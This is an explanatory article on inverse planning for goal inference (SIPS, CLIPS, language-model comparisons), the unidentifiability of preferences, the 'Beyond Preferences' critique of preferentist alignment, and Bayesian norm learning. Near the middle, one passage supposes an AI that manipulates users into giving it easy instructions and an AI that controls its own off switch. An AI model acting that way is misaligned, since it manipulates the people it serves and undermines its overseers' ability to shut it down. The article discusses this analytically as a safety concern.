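Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four gems and 25 household tasks. In the gem puzzles, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the human participants. CLIPS averaged 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the actions. In the household tasks, the corresponding averages for CLIPS were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, scored 0.29 on the gem puzzles, barely better than a blind guess. Its goal estimates had a correlation of 0.10 with human estimates,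 compared with 0.93 for CLIPS. But GPT-4V saw only the final frame of each animation and had one attempt, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

CLIPS considers every possible goal, which becomes impractical when there are many. The researchers point out that a particle filter like the one in SIPS could replace this step. CLIPS also can't ask "How many?", as a person would if the number wasn't clear from the plates.

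### How newer language models compare

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, did far better than GPT-4V. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3's goal estimates correlated with human ones at 0.81 on a similar set of two-player gem puzzles.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a formal description of a puzzle, a list of candidate goals and a random sample of an agent's actions. They compared the models with a conventional method that counts how many of the actions needed for each goal have already happened. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

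| Method | 10% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| Counting necessary actions | 45% | 99% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, got its high early score partly by hedging, naming about five goals at a time. More surprisingly, it also beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, when both saw every action. The prompt required probabilities first and an explanation afterwards. GPT-OSS-20B generated several times as much text per puzzle as GPT-5.4, so it probably reasoned more before it answered. The researchers did not test a prompt that asks for the reasoning first.

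In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an assistant speeds up someone's task when it has to infer the goal in real time. They ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning to keep them fast enough. In a grid puzzle, neither model saved any time, because its guesses kept changing and the assistant kept turning round. In household tasks, the models produced speed-ups of 9.4% and 17.7%.

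MindZero itself uses inverse planning to train a small language model. The model proposes several goals with probabilities, and receives a reward when a planner or another language model estimates that those goals make the observed actions likely. After training, the model no longer needs the planner. Models with 4 billion parameters produced speed-ups of 23.0% in the grid puzzle and 19.1% in the household tasks. With 12 human participants, the household speed-up was 19.7%, compared with 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference was not statistically significant.

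### Who writes the model of the world?

SIPS and CLIPS both need a person to write the rules of the environment and a description of the agent. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies this dependence on hand-written goals and rules as an obstacle to using Bayesian methods with open-ended instructions. Several groups have tried using a language model to write them instead.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built LIRAS, a system in which Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions for a puzzle and writes its rules in PDDL. Gemini also specifies what the agent might want or believe, and converts the images into symbols one grid square at a time. An extended version of SIPS then does the inference. The researchers tested LIRAS on nine kinds of human judgement, including the food-truck scenes from Baker and colleagues and gem puzzles with altered rules, such as reusable keys. Its correlations with people's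 judgements ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, compared with 0.33 to 0.81 for o3. According to the abstract, LIRAS did better in every domain, but o3 was ahead on three of the nine measures.

The inference step mattered. When Gemini wrote the same kind of model but answered the questions itself, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Writing the model was easier than it would be in ordinary life, because the instructions listed every action the agent could take.

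*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applied a similar idea to a robot arm. From one to three demonstrations, a model that handles images and text writes short programs that describe the intention, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would be if the program were right, and the model uses the scores to write better programs. The robot then makes a new plan for a new room. After one demonstration, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of planning with such a model alone, and after three it was 28 points higher. Engineers still have to supply the planner and the robot's basic skills.

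Language models can also suggest what else a person might have done, which an observer has to consider when judging why the person acted as they did. Researchers usually supply these alternatives themselves, but in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model generates them from the situation.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, question whether an observer needs to infer goals. An observer can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing just by knowing the routine of waiting for the green light and then going. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that predict the behaviour best, allowing for some error.

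ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, which included a different inverse-planning system but not SIPS. It was about as accurate as people at predicting human players, but those players were acting out ten routines the researchers gave them, so the test suited a method that looks for routines. People were better at predicting behaviour with a clear purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

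Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions. That may be enough to avoid bumping into someone, but a helper also needs to know the person's goal. A script for walking to a door and unlocking it could perfectly predict the actions of the agent who wasted its only key, without showing which gem the agent wanted.

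## Value learning and the critique of preferences

A system that helps people by inferring their goals has to interpret their failures. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published SIPS, they argued that AI systems will need to understand how people routinely fail to achieve their goals, "and not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired".

In value learning, an AI system learns what people value instead of having someone specify it by hand. A system that learned only from what people achieve might wrongly conclude that someone who keeps abandoning a diet doesn't care about their health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say there are gaps between people's goals and intentions, their intentions and actions, and their ideals and practices. SIPS models the gap between goals and intentions by assuming that people stop planning too early.

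Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the method in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He liked that it dealt with systematic mistakes. To do better than the person it learns from, a machine needs a model of how that person goes wrong, and he hoped that SIPS was a step towards a realistic one. But he doubted that it would work with many more goals, even with unlimited computing power. With three gems, usually only one explains a strange route well, but with thousands of possible goals, several might, because each has its own plausible failed plans.

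The later tests with hundreds of candidate words partly support Shah's doubt, since even exact inference gave the true word an average probability below 0.2. People who watched the same puzzles also often disagreed, so some of the ambiguity was in the behaviour itself.

### Bad planning or different goals?

A deeper problem is that behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from how badly they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set this out as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

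A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer who sees behaviour π can accept any pair for which p(R) = π. But for any behaviour π, every reward function belongs to such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π.

The agent who wasted its only key illustrates the problem. All of these explanations predict exactly the same moves:

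| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| The blue gem | It stops searching too early |
| That door open | Perfectly |
| To avoid the blue gem | It short-sightedly pursues the opposite of what it wants |
| Nothing | It moves by reflex |
| To make each of the moves it made | It takes whichever move is most rewarding now |

Suppose an observer initially considers the short-sighted gem hunter a hundred times as probable as the far-sighted door opener. If every move is equally likely under both explanations, Bayes' rule leaves the odds at a hundred to one, however long the observer watches.

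Watching the agent in a different maze helps identify its goal only if the observer already knows something about the planner. If the agent opens a door and then takes the gem behind it, the explanation that it wants doors open becomes less plausible. But an observer who allows any planner can keep that explanation by supposing that the agent picks up gems out of habit.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for having too many, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A little extra code, which runs the planner and records what it does, turns any program for a sensible explanation into one for the reflex explanation. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so an observer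 can't use simplicity to tell whether a person loves the blue gem or hates it.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

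People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone.

### What SIPS assumes

SIPS avoids the problem by making such assumptions in advance. It fixes the planner (a search with a limited budget and a particular heuristic) and the list of possible goals. Having that door open is not on the list, so SIPS cannot infer it as a goal.

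If the list of possible goals leaves out the agent's real goal, SIPS can assign a high probability to a wrong one. The probabilities of the three gems always add up to one, so if the agent only wanted to open the door, SIPS would give the blue gem a probability close to one. An assistant relying on that estimate might fetch two more keys for an agent who had already achieved its goal.

A wrong planner can be just as damaging. In Block Words, the wrong heuristic more than halved SIPS's accuracy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived exact conditions under which the standard models of behaviour can be wrong without leading to wrong conclusions about the reward function. They consider it practically impossible to eliminate errors in these models, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so the important question is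 whether a mostly accurate model is good enough.

The evidence is mixed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier results. One is that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to learn what would be best for a person only if the person chooses the best action more often than any other. Someone who reliably heads for the nearest door, even when another would be better, fails that condition. Another is that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. However, Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which more accurate models of behaviour led to smaller errors.

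The agent's beliefs are another unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from an agent's rewards to its model of the world. An agent who thinks keys are reusable would also open the door.

Schwarzer and colleagues propose inferring rewards without a model of behaviour. They train a system to map behaviour directly to reward, using examples whose goals are already known. They prove that with enough data, this does as well as any method can. However, the people being observed must behave in the same way as those in the training examples. Someone must also know the true goals behind the examples, so the normative assumptions are now in the goal labels.

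### Would a sensible person plan like this?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues later offered a different answer in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power, an idea called resource rationality, and cite SIPS as an example. They argue that this assumption, unlike a preference for simple explanations, may make it possible to identify what people want.

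Assuming that people make good use of limited resources rules out some absurd explanations, such as that an agent planned how to get a gem it was trying to avoid. But it doesn't rule out the agent who wanted the door open, since that agent planned perfectly well. Nor does it rule out the agent who wanted to make exactly the moves it made, since that agent got everything it wanted with hardly any planning. To exclude these two, an observer also needs assumptions about what people are likely to want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they discuss a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that gives a value of one to exactly what the person did.

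Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered resource rationality. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice, and that explaining biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection matters less for SIPS, which doesn't derive anyone's goals from evolution. Resource rationality is best seen as one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for, which makes their problem smaller but doesn't refute their theorem.

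### Four assumptions about preferences

Most of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is about the larger question of whether a system should try to satisfy people's preferences, even if it could infer them perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it usually shouldn't. They use "preferentist" for a group of four assumptions and say that most approaches to alignment make at least two of them.

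| Preferentist assumption | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent | Model limited planning, and the values and reasons behind preferences |
| Being rational means maximising expected utility, and AI systems should be designed and analysed accordingly | Allow systems whose preferences are coherent only within a task |
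| An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Align it with the standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant |
| An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Align it with standards that those affected can agree on |

The argument against the first assumption starts from the fact that a preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. People's reasons usually involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe something and evaluate it. If someone knows only that you preferred one film to another, they can't predict much about your taste in novels, but they can guess better if they also know that you found that film more honest.

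Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs those values against each other where possible, and then acts. They argue that some values can't readily be added into a single utility, as a defender of utility functions might propose. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where you would risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. You may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

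A utility function can't represent this gap, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. The person may merely be unsure which country is better, but the practical conclusion would be similar. An assistant that picked a country and steered the person towards it would be claiming to know something that nobody knows.

### Is it irrational to have gaps?

The standard argument for expected utility is that anyone who departs from it can be exploited. Suppose you have no preference between your violin and a certain holiday, or between that holiday and the same violin with a scratch on it. You might swap the violin for the holiday, and then the holiday for the scratched violin, which leaves you with a worse violin than you started with.

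The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that you can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option you have already turned down. This rule lets you take the holiday but not the scratched violin. Johan Gustafsson's version of the exploitation argument, the most extensive one, relies on the principle that a rational choice shouldn't depend on options that are no longer available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's rule gives reason to doubt that principle. Thornley takes no position on what rationality requires, and asks only how advanced AI systems will behave.

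They add that maximising utility is often computationally intractable and that the theory predicts little by itself, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. The theory also gives no guidance on which basic preferences are acceptable.

If gaps in preferences are permissible, they might make AI systems safer. A system that maximised its total reward across all its conversations would have a reason to manipulate users into giving it easy instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving a system complete preferences within each sequence of contexts but no preferences between different sequences. It would then try to do each job well without trying to influence which jobs it got.

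This proposal may not work. A system with no preference between being on and being off might switch itself off half the time. If it does its job well nine times out of ten when it is on, it does a good job 45% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. If it can tell early on how the job will go, it could instead switch off in every bad case and in four ninths of the good ones. It would still be off half the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5), but would do a good job the other half and never a bad one. It would prefer this result, so it has a reason to control its off switch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it is unclear how to engineer indifference between being on and off at scale, and that such preferences might be unnecessary if AI systems are kept limited in scope.

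### Standards instead of preferences

Preferences also change over time, and oppressive or addictive surroundings can shape them. A system that aims to satisfy them has to decide which ones count, and it can't do so from the preferences alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding the system to the standards of its role instead. A good assistant is open about its uncertainty, leaves hard choices to the person, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. It still needs to learn what the person wants, but it uses that information to do its job well.

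They argue that AI companies already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they rate higher. These raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they personally want.

When an AI system affects many people, the traditional answer is to add up their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi gave this a mathematical basis. If every person and the AI system maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must have the form

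U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where the weights w are fixed. The theorem doesn't apply if people's preferences have gaps, and it doesn't say how to compare one person's utility with another's. Adding up can also give too little protection to a minority. If most users would enjoy a model that copies short stories, a simple count favours copying, while a fair rule might give the writers a veto.

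Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected by each kind of system to negotiate standards for it, much as societies have traffic rules for drivers. They respond to the objection that people may not agree by arguing that designers can ask what people would agree to, that people can use separate systems when their choices don't affect others much, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

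The last reply is the strongest. Working out what people would agree to requires inferring their values, so the problem of identifying those values returns. Separate systems don't help when one person's AI endangers someone else, and for such cases the paper relies on the hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. It also argues that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial AI planner for all of humanity. Some developers may also have little incentive to accept burdensome standards unless others can penalize them for refusing.

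### How much of this applies to SIPS?

SIPS departs from part of the first assumption because the agents it models are not even approximately optimal. It also represents a goal as a condition to achieve, such as having the blue gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this representation more suitable for many purposes than a reward function.

But SIPS treats goals as final, although people often pursue one goal for the sake of another, a limitation Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020. It doesn't represent why the agent wants the blue gem, or whether the agent would still want it after thinking about it. That is enough for fetching a key, but not for the person with the diet, who may value both health and good food and never have settled how to weigh them. SIPS could only treat one of these as the goal and the other as a distraction.

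Sequential Inverse Plan Search can also wrongly attribute a failure to poor planning. Someone who leaves their passport at home may have forgotten it, or may have decided not to travel. An assistant that always assumed poor planning would keep trying to get them on the plane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned that even helpful uses of the method could reduce people's autonomy, and that governments and security agencies could use similar technology for surveillance.

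*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* still allows a role for inverse planning. An assistant could use it, as CLIPS does, to estimate what a person is trying to do, while separate standards determine how the assistant should respond.

### Learning the rules from what people do

Those standards need a source, and many social rules are unwritten. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) introduces agents that infer such rules by watching others. Each agent assumes that everyone pursues their own interests while mostly following a shared set of norms. Behaviour that seems to go against someone's interests is then evidence of a norm.

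They call the framework a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, each with its own rewards. Here, an agent also pays a cost for breaking any rule it believes in:

adjusted reward = own reward − Σ P(norm) × cost × violation

The violation term is 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 otherwise. Some norms are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

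To learn a norm, the observer compares how probable an action would be with and without that norm. Suppose a hungry agent walks past a neighbour's apple. Taking the apple is worth 2 more than walking on if no norm forbids it, and 2 less if one does. With the Boltzmann formula that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use, the agent walks past with probability 0.12 without the norm and 0.88 with it. An observer who starts with a 5% belief in the norm moves to 28% after seeing this once, 74% after twice and 96% after three times. If someone takes an apple, the belief falls.

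Assuming that norms are shared makes inference much easier, because the observer can combine evidence from everyone and doesn't have to infer what each agent believes about the rules.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world with apple trees, a river and 68 possible norms. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of them. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false norms described things that never happened. For example, because the others kept the river clean, the newcomer concluded that moving around was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted.

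The newcomer also missed a real norm. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. The newcomer's belief in this obligation reached only 0.4, and in many runs it concluded that the rule didn't exist. SIPS was designed to avoid the same kind of mistake about goals. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that better learners should distinguish failing to follow a norm from not having one. A planner with a limited search budget might help with that, though they did not test one.

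Agents who followed the norms collected more apples in total and ruined fewer fields, mainly because someone cleaned the river. Prohibitions survived as new agents replaced old ones, even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. One likely reason is that agents reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and so abandoned long tasks halfway.

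In another experiment, three agents with no established norms watched each other and converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. This result limits what norm learning can contribute to the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, because watching a society can reveal which rules people follow but not whether those affected would accept the rules if asked.

### Zhi-Xuan's current research

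After finishing the doctoral thesis in 2025, Zhi-Xuan became an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore. The grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* describes a programme of more than four years that extends from helping one person to helping groups reach agreement.

For individuals, Zhi-Xuan intends to build a web assistant that infers a user's goal and plans its actions with an explicit model of the websites it uses, and computer-game characters that work out what the player is trying to do. Unlike CLIPS, these assistants could ask questions. For larger groups, Zhi-Xuan intends to model teammates in detail and passers-by more roughly, and to continue the work on norms and institutions.

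The part of the programme closest to the critique of preferences concerns how people argue, negotiate and come to endorse a principle. As a test case, Zhi-Xuan proposes a system called AutoMeta, which would weigh reviewers' arguments about a scientific paper and draft an overall judgement. Zhi-Xuan plans to have a prototype, and a theory of deliberation based on reasons, three and a half years into the programme.

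The proposal justifies the programme partly by describing SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods, although in the original tests it was that much faster only in the gem mazes. The proposal also argues that language models are too unreliable at planning and at understanding other minds. They have improved at both since CLIPS was compared with GPT-4V, so the new assistants will face much stronger competition than CLIPS did.
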